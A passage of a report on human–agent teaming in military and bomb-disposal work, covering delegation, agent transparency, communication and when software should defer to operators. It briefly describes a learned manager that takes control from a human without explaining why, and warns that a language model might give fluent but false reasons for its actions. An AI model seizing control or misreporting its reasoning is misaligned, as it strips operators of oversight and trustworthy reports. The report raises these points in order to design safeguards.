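*History Matters* (2026) applies learning to a chain of command in which agent A controls agent B, which controls agent C. Each can do a task, pass it down or do nothing. Each choice carries its own penalty, which is smaller for delegating than for doing the work. In the simplest version, control runs only downwards and every agent has learned its own job beforehand. This resembles a formal military hierarchy, but in practice subordinates also report problems and suggest alternatives.

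A human can delegate authority to an agent by degrees. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) measures delegation on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the agent only recommends and a human decides, and at 1 the agent acts without review. In between, the system blends the agent's action with a baseline, which a human may have specified. Blending makes sense for quantities such as the share of money to put into an investment, but it works badly for many decisions in the field. If the human wants to pass a tree on the left and the agent on the right, the average of the two routes leads into the tree.

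Learned managers also conflict with the Army Research Laboratory's rule that the agent stays subordinate. In the system that Fuchs and colleagues designed, the manager can take control from the human, and its training does not require it to explain why. A military version could let the manager only propose a change of control, or could let the human reverse one. It would then have to be trained with people who sometimes refuse, because a manager trained only with people who always comply would wrongly predict what happens after it recommends a handover.

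## What must the human and the agent tell each other?

A well-timed transfer of control can still go wrong, because whoever receives the decision may not know enough to make it. An operator who takes back a vehicle needs to know where it is, what it was doing and why it stopped. An agent that takes over from her needs to know what she was trying to achieve, including any changes since the briefing. The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09, which Barnes, Chen and Hill quote, requires the interface to an autonomous weapon to be understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those requirements concern what the operator can see and do, but designers still have to decide how the agent learns what she wants.

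### What each side has to send

The human mainly sends intent, constraints and corrections. A military commander's intent is the overall objective rather than a specific plan for reaching it. It usually includes competing goals, such as taking a hill as fast as possible with the fewest casualties. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues point out that subordinates may drop the plan if they find a better way to achieve the intent, or even a better objective. An agent that has received only the plan cannot do this. In IMPACT, the control station for mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles, the operator therefore enters priorities along with each play, such as how much speed matters compared with having the right sensor. The software displays how well each candidate plan meets them.

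Constraints rule out ways of doing the job, such as flying over a hospital. Corrections change the agent's work in progress, for example when the human gives more weight to speed or substitutes a drone for the late robot at the bridge. Changing the weights is usually more useful than changing the plan, because the agent can apply the new weights to later choices too.

The agent tells the human its status, its reasons, its forecasts and how uncertain it is about those forecasts. It also has to make the division of labour clear. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, argue that both sides need to know which tasks belong to the human, which belong to the agent and which need both.

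Suppose a small boat stops beside the fuel pier of a naval base. The operator calls a surveillance play for the pier and makes speed the top priority. The agent proposes sending an uncrewed patrol boat, which would arrive in nine minutes. It adds that an aerial drone could get there in four, but that a helicopter exercise has closed the airspace over the pier until noon. The operator has heard on the radio that the exercise ended early, so she tells the agent to ignore the closure. The agent switches to the aerial drone and warns that haze may keep its camera from picking out faces. She accepts this, but orders the drone to stay above 100 metres because the boat may only be carrying a family out fishing. The agent repeats the height limit and launches the drone. Two minutes later the boat starts to leave. The drone cannot both follow it and watch the pier, so the agent asks which she prefers,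 and she tells it to follow the boat as far as the breakwater.

The agent saved five minutes by including a reason with its first proposal. If it had sent only the choice of vehicle and the arrival time, the operator would not have known that an outdated restriction was slowing the mission down. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent lists the constraints behind its plan and a human tells it to disregard one of them because of intelligence reports the agent doesn't have. The agent also needed to ask about the departing boat, because the operator had requested a quick look at the pier and hadn't said what to do if a boat moved.

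### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what the agent tells the human into three levels. Its SAT model builds on Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean and projects what will happen next. The model lists what an interface must show for the human to understand the agent in these three ways. The example messages come from the fuel pier.

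| SAT level | What the agent conveys | Example message | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | "Patrol boat 2 is leaving the south jetty for the fuel pier." | Whether it is doing what she asked |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Aerial drone rejected: airspace over the pier closed until noon." | Whether its reasons still hold |
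| 3 | Its forecast, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Arrival in 7 to 11 minutes. The suspect boat may have left by then." | Whether the likely result is good enough |

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but an agent can skip a level of transparency. Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. This shortcut would be dangerous in the fuel pier case, because the mistake was in the reasons, which the operator would not see.

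The model is meant to reduce both misuse and disuse, not to increase trust. A transparent interface should make people trust an agent less if it performs poorly.

Some of this information is easy to show graphically. Chen, Procci and colleagues describe a proposed map display in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive and more solid the better its equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. Uncertainty is harder to show because people misread probabilities, especially extreme ones. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, but the odds improve from 19:1 to 99:1. The 2014 report recommends ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, along with training.

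It also recommends presenting military outcomes as chances of success, not chances of failure. This advice is more questionable because, according to research the report cites, people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss and fewer when the same choice is framed as a gain. An agent that always reported the chance of success would tend to push commanders towards caution.

### The base-defence experiments

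Two experiments tested the SAT model on a simplified version of IMPACT, with college students as operators. In the earlier one, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), every participant completed 24 missions in three blocks of eight. Each block used a different level of transparency: the basic plan, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and forecasts, including uncertainty. For each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice.

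Participants also received outside information, such as intelligence or a statement of the commander's intent, that the agent had not taken into account. This information supported plan A, the agent's first choice, in 15 of the 24 missions (about 63 percent) and plan B in the other nine. To do better than someone who always accepted the agent's first choice, participants had to work out when its reasoning had missed something.

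Performance improved with each added level of transparency. Misuse and disuse were lower in the two more transparent conditions than with the basic plan alone, and participants trusted the agent more when they saw its forecasts. Mercado and colleagues did not find that the extra information slowed people down or added to their workload, although earlier research had.

The most transparent condition combined forecasts with uncertainty, so it was unclear which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) separated the two in a follow-up study, having reported early results in 2016. One condition gave the plan and the reasons, another added forecasts, and a third added uncertainty as well. Participants performed best when they had all this information. The improvement was clearest in correct rejections, where they turned down the agent's first choice when the alternative was right, and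 correct acceptances followed the same trend.

This time the extra information slowed people down, although it again did not increase their reported workload. The difference may be due to the screen layout as much as the content. Mercado and colleagues had used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. The follow-up moved most of the information to a separate area below the map, with text and a sliding scale, which gave participants another place to look.

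The effect on trust is less clear. Barnes, Chen and Hill write that displaying uncertainty did not significantly raise trust ratings in the follow-up, while Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues write that trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose with transparency. These statements can both be true if showing forecasts raised trust and showing uncertainty did not, a pattern that Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found across two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* reports that showing uncertainty may reduce both trust and ease of use. For a military buyer, the accuracy result should count for more, because a display that helps people reject bad plans is useful even if it doesn't increase their trust in the agent.

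Neither experiment resembled a continuing conversation. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues note that every trial in the SAT research was a snapshot, unaffected by earlier trials. Unlike the operator at the fuel pier, participants could not tell the agent what it had missed and see whether its next plan was better.

### Why uncertainty did not help with the infantry robot

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) is a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. It chooses its own actions, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or taking cover. Its display is much sparser than IMPACT's because soldiers under fire can only glance at it. Icons show the robot's plan, the main reason for it (saving time, for example) and the expected result.

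Selkowitz and colleagues (2017), whose experiment Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, asked participants to watch a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used four versions of the display: one with basic information, one that added reasons, one that also added forecasts, and one that also added uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its actions better and trusted it more with forecasts than with reasons alone. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for roughly 6 percent of the variation in comprehension scores and 10 percent of the variation in trust. Adding uncertainty did not help further, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. Workload was the same with all four displays. An earlier ASM experiment also found that showing uncertainty did not increase trust, although showing the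 robot's reasons did.

Time pressure may help explain the difference, since an infantry squad reacts within seconds while a base-defence planner can study a screen, but it does not by itself make information about uncertainty useless. The forecasts also took time to read, and they helped. Chen, Procci and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and colleagues in which a scheduling aid used colours to show how reliable each piece of information was (green for fully reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor). When the task became demanding, the performance of participants who saw the colours fell less than that of participants who did not.

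The display format may matter more. The ASM's uncertainty appeared as halos around symbols on a small picture, which a participant scanning for threats could easily miss or misread. The base-defence display used text and a scale. Nobody swapped the formats between the two tasks, so this explanation is untested.

The most convincing explanation is that the participants had different jobs. In the base-defence experiments they chose between two plans, and uncertainty about one was a reason to take the other. The ASM participants watched the robot and answered questions about it, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that this task did not require the extra detail. The halos also concerned what the robot had perceived, while the uncertainty in base defence concerned how a plan would turn out. If the difference in jobs is the right explanation, showing uncertainty should help ASM users once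 they can overrule the robot's choice of route. An experiment could test this by giving half the participants that power and leaving the display unchanged.

### Commands, controlled language and open dialogue

The SAT model covers the content of messages but not their wording. Chen and Barnes (2014) distinguished three grades of language that a machine might process. The simplest is a fixed set of commands, such as "move to the north of the building". Soldiers can learn these commands quickly, and they can also take the form of gestures or vibration patterns on the skin.

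Harris and Barber (2014) tested commercial speech recognisers for commanding small robots. Barnes, Chen and Hill report that accuracy was generally 70 to 80 percent with a vocabulary limited to the task. It fell to about 5 percent when the vocabulary was much larger than the robot needed, most likely because more words sounded alike. Even 70 to 80 percent is low for a weapon or a bomb-disposal robot. At 75 percent, a sequence of three commands would be recognised correctly about 42 percent of the time, if the errors were independent. Researchers responded by building a moderate vocabulary from the way soldiers actually speak.

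Controlled language is the middle grade. Scientists from the Army Research Laboratory and the United Kingdom developed Controlled English, a restricted form of English that people can write and software can translate into logic. Users describe their field as a set of rules. An analyst might write that a lorry which visits an ammunition depot and then a launch site may be carrying rockets. If one report places a lorry at the depot and another places it at the launch site, the software can connect the two reports, which a fixed command system could not do.

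In laboratory work by Mott and colleagues (2015), Controlled English software trained with a military intelligence officer and then worked with a human partner on intelligence analyses. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues warn that such a system may be brittle in new situations. For example, if the enemy began moving rockets in ambulances, a rule about lorries would miss them until somebody rewrote it.

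Open dialogue has no such limits on vocabulary or subject, but it requires the agent to understand what people leave unsaid. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put down a glass of water. The speaker does not want the glass dropped, or even set on the floor. A person would look for a table and ask only if there wasn't one. In 2019 the researchers judged that Siri and Alexa lacked the world knowledge needed to collaborate in a complex setting.

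These findings predate today's language models, and the 5 percent figure, from 2014, should not be used to judge current speech recognisers. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, expect conversational interfaces to let operators give complex instructions, receive live updates and ask for clarification under stress. Their forecast is based on a review of published research rather than a trial.

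Better language processing leaves some older problems unsolved. Both sides know beforehand what a fixed command will do, but a free sentence can have several reasonable readings. "Keep an eye on the pier" leaves unclear whether the drone may leave to follow a boat. The software must also connect words to the right objects on the ground, which is difficult if there are two piers. A fluent explanation may also be false. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues expected opaque machine-learning systems to need an extra layer of software to interpret their results. If a language model serves as that layer, it may produce a plausible reason that played no part in choosing the route, and the operator would then be checking the wrong thing. Trials of current models should therefore count wrong actions and false reasons as well as misheard words.

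Pictures can be quicker than any of these grades of language. In a simulation by Oron-Gilad (2014), nine people with combat experience in the Israel Defense Forces played ground commanders who exchanged marked-up images with a drone. They found it workable to combine changing snapshots with fixed landmarks. Because a human operator played the drone's software, the study supports the format but does not show that an agent could choose what to mark.

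### What the agent has to work out for itself

No supervisor can spell out everything, but human teammates can work from incomplete instructions because each has a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to other people. They use it to decide when to "push" information to a partner and when to "pull" it by asking. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues think an agent can do useful work with a cruder substitute, a model of what its partner wants and is likely to do.

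Wang and colleagues (2016) built such a model into a simulated reconnaissance robot. The robot estimated its human partner's preferences, took them into account when making decisions, and revised its estimates after seeing the human's choices. It also explained its recommendations in text messages. Preliminary results suggested that participants who understood the basis of the robot's decisions were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, and less likely to ignore a low-ability robot when it was right.

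An agent's model of a human can be wrong, so the human needs a way to see it. The ASM's display includes the robot's estimate of what its squad is doing. If the display shows the squad taking cover from an attack when it has actually stopped to rest, a soldier can see the mistake before the robot acts on it. When Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues described the project in 2018, soldiers could not yet correct the estimate through the display, but the researchers planned to add controls for this.

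The agent must also decide when to interrupt. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), list the choices: what to communicate, when, through which channel, and when to repeat, update or confirm it. A simple rule would be to interrupt if p × G is greater than C, where p is the chance that the message changes the operator's decision, G is the gain from changing it now instead of at her next pause, and C is the harm from distracting her. Suppose her next pause is five minutes away, there is a 10 percent chance that news of a blocked road would make her reroute a convoy, and rerouting now is worth 30 points more than rerouting then. Interrupting her is then worth 3 points, so the agent should do it if the distraction would cause less harm than that. It should send the message while she is filling in a log, but probably not while she is guiding a medic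 through a minefield.

The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has to estimate all three numbers, and two of them depend on what she is thinking. An agent that doesn't know why she chose the road cannot tell whether the blockage matters to her.

An urgent message can also come too late to be useful. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues write that in a driverless car, a display that calls for immediate action may lead the driver to intervene wrongly or to take over too slowly to prevent a crash. They would automate the emergency response and use the display for what lies further ahead, such as congestion or pedestrians near the road. For a military agent, this means warning the operator of a coming decision while she still has time to think about it.

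Sometimes the agent should object to an order. Briggs and Scheutz (2012) had a robot show distress when people ordered it to destroy simulated buildings, and found that this could influence their decisions. Barnes, Chen and Hill doubt that the effect would occur in real operations. They suggest instead that the agent show the likely consequences of a dangerous order and base its warning on military doctrine. This seems better because an operator can check a forecast of civilian casualties but learns nothing from a machine's apparent distress.

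### Communicating under silence, jamming and overload

The need for regular communication conflicts with the conditions in which soldiers work. Radio transmissions can reveal a unit's position, and an enemy can jam them. A soldier on patrol also needs to watch her surroundings and keep her hands on her weapon. Barnes, Chen and Hill therefore call for interfaces that are light, quiet and hard to observe.

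Touch meets some of these requirements. In a field experiment at Fort Benning, Georgia, soldiers on a reconnaissance mission responded faster and more accurately to signals from a vibrating vest than to traditional signals. Gesture control has had mixed results. Soldiers rated instrumented gloves highly but controlled a robot more accurately with a tablet, and the gloves' wireless link raised security concerns. A vest hides a message from people nearby, but a robot on the far side of a hill still has to send that message by radio.

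Workload sets another limit. In the simplest case that Hussein and colleagues describe, interaction time grows in proportion to the number of machines. If each vehicle needs 15 seconds of attention, checking eight takes two minutes, and by then the information about the first is two minutes old.

Scali and Macredie argue that transparency breaks down when there is too much to convey in the time available. The human's capacity is fixed, so the agent must either compress information or leave some out. They suggest that the agent adjust the level of detail as conditions change. For example, a software navigator directs a human driver to a series of locations. When there are few locations, it shows the exact position and order of each. When they start arriving too fast, it switches to a map showing where they are densest and gives the exact position of only the next one. The driver may misread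 the new map unless she has practised with both maps and the navigator makes the switch obvious. The coarser map also hides details she might need. Scali and Macredie offer this as a hypothesis to test.

A shared plan reduces the need for messages because each side can predict what the other will do. The agent has to report only departures from the plan. At the fuel pier, the operator and the agent might agree that the drone will circle for 20 minutes, report only if somebody lands, and return to the south jetty if it loses contact for more than five minutes. Even with the radio jammed, she would know roughly where to find the drone.

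Under this arrangement, silence could mean that nobody has landed, that the drone has crashed, or that an enemy is jamming its report. A short signal at agreed times would let her tell the first case from the other two, but each signal gives the enemy another chance to locate the drone. The plan also becomes less reliable the longer the silence lasts. If she learns after ten minutes that friendly divers are working beside the south jetty, she cannot tell the drone to land elsewhere, but she can still move the divers because she knows where the drone will go.

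## How do bomb-disposal teams share decisions with robots?

Most bomb-disposal robots have been remotely controlled. A technician steers the robot by camera, moves its arm with a controller and makes every decision, which is level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Software takes part in the decision only when its output can change what the team does next, for example when it marks an object as a probable mine.

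How much of a robot is automated doesn't determine how much it influences the technician's decisions. A robot dog needs a lot of software to keep its balance on a staircase, but the technician alone decides what to do about the bomb. A program that marks objects in drone pictures doesn't control any movement, but it influences which objects she examines.

### Who does what at each step

The table shows the usual division of work in a disposal task and notes where recent trials have changed it.

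| Step | Who senses | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the area | People with detectors; drones in trials | Search team; planning software in trials | Team commander | People on foot; drones in trials |
| Detect an object | People with detectors or cameras; drones in trials | Operator; software that flags objects in trials | Operator | Operator or software marks the position |
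| Identify it | Robot's cameras and X-ray | Operator; software that suggests a type in trials | Operator | Operator records the finding |
| Approach it | Robot's cameras | Operator | Operator | Robot under hand control; software handles stairs and doors in trials |
| Open or move it | Cameras, plus touch feedback on newer robots | Operator | Operator | Robot arm under hand control |
| Render it safe | Robot's cameras | Operator | Operator | Robot at the operator's command, or a technician in person |
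| Confirm it is safe | Robot's cameras, or a technician in person | Operator | Operator | Operator declares the area safe |

People make the decisions at every step. Software mostly helps early in the task, by suggesting what to look at, and with the robot's movement. The technician still does nearly all the work on the explosive device.

One reason is a shortage of training examples. De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues point out in *Dual use security robotics* that no training set can include every imaginable improvised device in every type of soil. They also describe a large gap between the demining robots in research laboratories and the tools used in the field, where intelligent robots are still scarce. The other reason is that a mistake during the later steps can set off the device, so there may be no second attempt.

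### What driving by hand costs

The Talon, a tracked robot that US forces used widely in Iraq and Afghanistan, sends pictures to soldiers, who do all the interpretation. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, it carries up to seven cameras, and on flat ground soldiers can view the pictures at a control box as far as a mile away. They learn to look for signs such as loose wires or a patch of ground that is unusually clean.

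Bomb-disposal operators usually worked from a flat camera picture. *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation* (Tyczka, Wright and colleagues, 2012) reported that nearly all disposal robots of the time used a single standard-definition view. Operators judged distance from shadows or by touching the object with the robot's arm, and touching it risked setting it off. They also could not feel what the arm touched. L3Harris (2021), which makes disposal robots, compares working with a basic joystick to tying shoelaces with numb fingers.

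A robot that is too clumsy for the job puts a person back in danger. When the robot cannot finish, the operator has to put on a protective suit and walk to the device, according to a former British special forces soldier quoted in *Замість сапера до вибухівки піде гуманоїд Roger*, on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. He now works for a robot maker and has a product to sell, but the danger is real. *British Army acquires bomb disposal robots*, from UA.News, reports that 23 British disposal specialists died during the conflict in Northern Ireland.

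The US Army therefore sponsored work on better vision and touch. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, Pezzaniti, Edmondson and colleagues (2009) fitted a Talon robot with stereo cameras and a 3D screen, and had sergeants do the same kinds of tasks with flat and 3D views. In a further test there in September 2009, ten soldiers completed seven scenarios. With the 3D view, they were 6.5 to 32 percent faster in six of the seven and made fewer mistakes in six.

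*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a later study at the fort that added touch feedback. Nine participants drove, searched and handled objects with a Talon that had stereo vision and a controller that pushed back against the hand when the gripper met resistance. Stereo vision significantly reduced the time they took. The touch controller also seemed to help, but its effect on time was not statistically significant. Participants reported a lower workload with each.

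L3Harris reports better results for its own touch controller. It says the Army Research Laboratory found that the controller cut completion time by 20.2 percent and workload by 18.6 percent compared with a standard one. The company doesn't say how many people took part. If the test was as small as the one with nine participants, chance could explain much of a 20 percent average saving.

UK forces nevertheless already have robots with touch feedback. L3Harris has supplied the UK with 122 of its large T7 robots, which have this feature. DE&S, the British defence ministry's procurement body, describes a £32 million purchase of 50 smaller T4s in *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*. The T4s also have touch feedback and can get into spaces too tight for the T7. DE&S delivered the first of them in September 2025, as ADS reported in *DE&S delivers first batch of L3Harris T4 robots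 to UK forces* (2025).

Voice commands can reduce how much an operator has to do by hand. In experiments at Fort Benning that Barnes and colleagues summarise, soldiers saved time and effort when they commanded the robot's arm by voice while driving by hand. Voice was also faster for menu choices, such as enlarging a picture of a suspected bomb. It was worse for aiming the camera or steering, because those movements are continuous and spoken commands come in separate steps.

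All these improvements help the technician see, feel and act at a distance, but none lets the robot help decide what to do next.

### Doors, stairs and shared driving

Software has begun to take over some of the robot's movement. In *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation* (February 2025), the UK Ministry of Defence announced a four-day trial by its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Robots, including robot dogs, opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected improvised devices and fired disrupters at them. Drones with image-recognition software looked for threats and watched the safety cordon.

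The drones influenced decisions more than the robot dogs did, though the dogs got more press coverage. When a drone shows somebody inside the cordon, the commander has a reason to stop work. A dog that opens a door is only carrying out a decision the technician has already made.

The ministry did not state who gave the command to fire. Its phrase "robot dogs that can defuse explosives" could suggest that software chose when to fire, but it also said the benefit was that robots could perform more tasks remotely, which fits an operator at the controls better. It also did not publish how many doors the robots tried and failed to open, or how often the drones missed a person or reported one who wasn't there. Dstl ran three more trials of land robots for bomb disposal between February and December 2025, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Bomb Disposal* (2025).

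A prototype called Roger, from the American start-up Minerva Humanoids, divides the work in a similar way. According to the company's account, reported by 24tv.ua, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's two arms with her own, while software handles balance, walking and getting up after a fall. This lets her concentrate on the explosive device instead of the robot's footing.

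An operator and software can also steer a robot together. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested this on a walking robot with ten participants. The controller combined the operator's commands with the software's, giving the software a weight of 0.3, which dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operator effort was about 51 percent lower than under full manual control. Completion times were similar, at 26.4 seconds with shared control and 24.6 without, and nine of the ten participants said they would prefer shared control for long periods of work.

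*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared blended control with switching, in which either the human or the software steers at a time. Twenty participants directed a robot through a headset. The study found no significant difference in workload or in how much control participants felt they had. This is compatible with the first study's result, because that study compared software help with no help, while this one compared two ways of providing it. Together they suggest that operators benefit when software does some of the steering, and that the method of sharing may matter less.

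Neither study used a disposal robot, and there is little published evidence on shared control of disposal robots. The walking-robot trials involved avoiding a table leg and each lasted less than half a minute, whereas work beside a device can take an hour, and an unexpected movement caused by the software could be fatal. A cautious design would give the software's input its full weight while the robot crosses the room and no weight once the arm is within reach of the object.

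### Software that looks for munitions

Image recognition changes how operators decide where explosives are and what they are. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence in April 2026, describes a second Dstl trial, with 33 Engineer Regiment, the British Army's specialists in explosive disposal and search. Over several weeks at the regiment's base in Essex, the team placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions across varied terrain. Small drones sent sensor data to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions.

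According to New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer*, the drones carried ordinary and thermal cameras, as well as magnetometers, which detect metal by its effect on the magnetic field. If an operator sees a new kind of threat on her screen, she can upload the image and data to update the model. The ministry considers this rapid retraining critical because threats change quickly, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

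Retraining lets the operator correct the agent as well as receive its suggestions. It also makes her mistakes more serious. If she labels a mine as scrap metal and the model learns from it, the model may not flag similar mines for the next operator. Teaching a model a new object can also make it worse at recognising old ones. Someone therefore has to test each updated model against the earlier threats before anyone relies on it, and the ministry has not said who does this.

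The ministry published neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, possibly because the technical details are classified, as New Atlas reports. Even with those figures, a trial of this size could not have shown that the tool is safe to rely on. If the trial used 60 replicas and the software found all of them, the true miss rate could still be almost 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

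The US Army is developing similar software, which it calls aided target recognition. According to an engineer cited in *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project* (Lafontaine, 2024), a soldier no longer has to watch a sensor feed all the time and need only confirm what the algorithm detects. This saves a great deal of attention. The soldier can still reject false alarms, but she cannot correct a miss because her screen doesn't mark the objects the algorithm failed to detect.

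Some evidence supports leaving detection to software and identification to people. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants worked with small robot vehicles in a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. The task had three parts: spotting a possibly important object and stopping, identifying it, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. Participants who did everything by hand spotted 37 percent of the objects. Spotting accuracy was 67 percent when software did all three parts and the human could override the last two, and 58 percent when the human did only the identification.

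For identification and response, having the human identify the object and software do the rest worked better than either full manual control or full automation, except when the operator was very busy. Operators sometimes made results worse by overriding the software. The best division of work therefore depended on how much else the operator had to do, which supports letting it change during the task. However, mistakes matter less in a model city than in real work, and even the best spotting rate would be too low for mine clearance because it would leave a third of the mines in the ground.

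AIDED, a European project for detecting explosive devices, combines robots with different sensors to try to miss fewer devices. De Cubber and colleagues describe two ground robots and a drone. The ground robots carry metal detectors, and one also has a laser instrument that analyses what an object is made of. The drone carries ground-penetrating radar, which can find plastic mines that a metal detector would miss. Software combines the readings because suspicious metal detected with one sensor may turn out to be a tin can when checked with another.

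The operator sets the mission's goals, and a planning program works out how to use the robots given their positions and the time available. The operator then chooses the plan. While the robots work, the same interface shows their state and the data they collect. This makes AIDED an agent that takes part in decisions at both the search and the detection steps. De Cubber and colleagues report no detection rates for it, so it is still unclear whether three machines miss fewer munitions than one.

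### When the agent has to ask

A missed munition does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose software surveys a field that farmers will return to and finds an object with probability p of being a munition. The software can leave the object alone, have the team treat it as a munition, or send the image to the operator to check.

Harm in this example is measured in minutes of the team's time. Treating a harmless object as a munition wastes 20 minutes, and asking the operator takes one. A missed munition may kill somebody, and is counted as 10,000 minutes. This last number reflects how much delay people will accept to prevent a death. No program can work that out from data, so a human has to set it before the work starts.

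Leaving the object has an expected loss of 10,000p minutes, and treating it as a munition has an expected loss of 20(1 − p) minutes. If the operator always judges correctly, asking takes one minute whatever the object is. The agent should therefore leave an object without asking only if p is below 0.01 percent (1 in 10,000), and treat it as a munition without asking only if p is above 95 percent. In general, it should ask when p is between C/M and 1 − C/F, where C is the loss from asking, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm.

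Real operators make mistakes. The last column of the table assumes that the operator recognises every harmless object but overlooks one munition in ten.

| Chance that the object is a munition | Loss if the agent leaves it | Loss if the team treats it as a munition | Loss if the agent asks a perfect operator | Loss if the agent asks an operator who misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5 | 20.0 | 1 | 1.05 |
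| 0.1% | 10 | 20.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 19.8 | 1 | 11 |
| 5% | 500 | 19.0 | 1 | 51 |
| 98% | 9,800 | 0.4 | 1 | 981 |

When the operator can make mistakes, asking her is best only if the chance that the object is a munition is between about 0.011 and 1.9 percent. At 5 percent, the team does better to treat the object as a munition straight away. Even if she looks at the picture and calls the object harmless, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that it is a munition, and leaving it would have an expected loss of 52 minutes.

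This suggests an uneven rule for whose decision takes precedence. Either the human or the agent should be able to declare an object dangerous, but above a certain probability of danger, neither should be able to declare it safe based on a picture. The agent remains subordinate as long as a human commander sets the rule and can change it.

A low threshold for asking also produces many questions. If a survey finds 3,000 objects with more than a 0.01 percent chance of being munitions, the operator needs 50 hours to look at them all. With her time that scarce, the agent has to ask fewer questions or the team has to find more operators. The agent also needs accurate probabilities. Software that cannot tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 will leave some objects that it should have asked about.

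Experiments with RoboLeader, the Army's convoy agent, support the idea that the effort of checking an agent matters. In one experiment summarised by Barnes and colleagues, some participants used a version prone to false alarms and others used a version prone to missing problems. Participants scanned for targets better with the version prone to false alarms, although earlier research had found false alarms more damaging because people stop believing an agent that often raises them. Participants could dismiss a false alarm with a quick look at the map, whereas those who knew that the agent missed problems had to keep checking the map themselves. Barnes and colleagues therefore accept a tendency towards false alarms only if people can check them easily and there are not too many.

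### Clearing a lane

The right threshold depends on the mission. De Cubber and colleagues contrast humanitarian demining, which can be slow but must clear nearly every mine, with military demining, which must open a passage quickly and can tolerate some error. Suppose the first vehicles through a minefield have no crew, so a miss counts as only 1,000, but the enemy is shooting, so a false alarm counts as 100 and a question as 5. The agent should then leave any object with less than a 0.5 percent chance of being a mine. It would leave an object with a 0.1 percent chance without asking, though in the farmer's field it would refer the same object to the operator.

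Army engineers can also clear a lane by setting off a long explosive charge across the minefield, so they don't need to identify every object in the lane. They mainly decide where to clear, when to send the charge forward and when to detonate it.

In 2026 the US Army tested ways to breach obstacles such as minefields without people in the lane. On 14 April the 10th Mountain Division used a driverless Ford F-250 pickup to lay and detonate a line charge in a simulated minefield at Fort Drum, New York (Army Recognition, *U.S. Army tests autonomous SLICE mine-breaching system*, 2026). In August the 20th Engineer Brigade ran a larger experiment, Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, where soldiers built digital routes and then dispatched autonomous trucks to carry out the breach (Allums, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*,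 2026). This resembles calling a play, since the soldiers chose the action and the place and the software drove the trucks.

A shotgun turret protected the trucks from enemy drones. Its software tracked drones by sound and sight, but a human had to authorise the shot. Allums also reports that a truck locked onto drones and shot them down within seconds, so the person authorising the shot had very little time to judge whether a target was hostile. In a separate part of the experiment, a company team used algorithms to look for hidden mines in aerial images, according to Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026). This work was slow enough for people to study the images.

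Allums, who writes for the Army, describes the breaches as successful. An Axios reporter who watched from the range confirms that the charge went off and that the turret hit two flying targets. Neither account includes how many mines the charge would have left behind, how many the image software missed, or how often a soldier had to take over a truck. The experiment shows that the machines can do the job on a prepared range, but a commander would want to know more before sending troops down the lane.

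The trucks also depend on communications that an enemy will try to cut. Hernandez (2026) reports in *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* that the brigade devoted an event in June to securing the data links that autonomous machines need. As with the navy's underwater mine hunters, the soldiers therefore have to decide beforehand what a truck will do if it loses its link. It may block the only lane if it stops, or bring a large explosive charge close to friendly troops if it carries on.

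## How do firefighters and incident commanders share decisions with agents?

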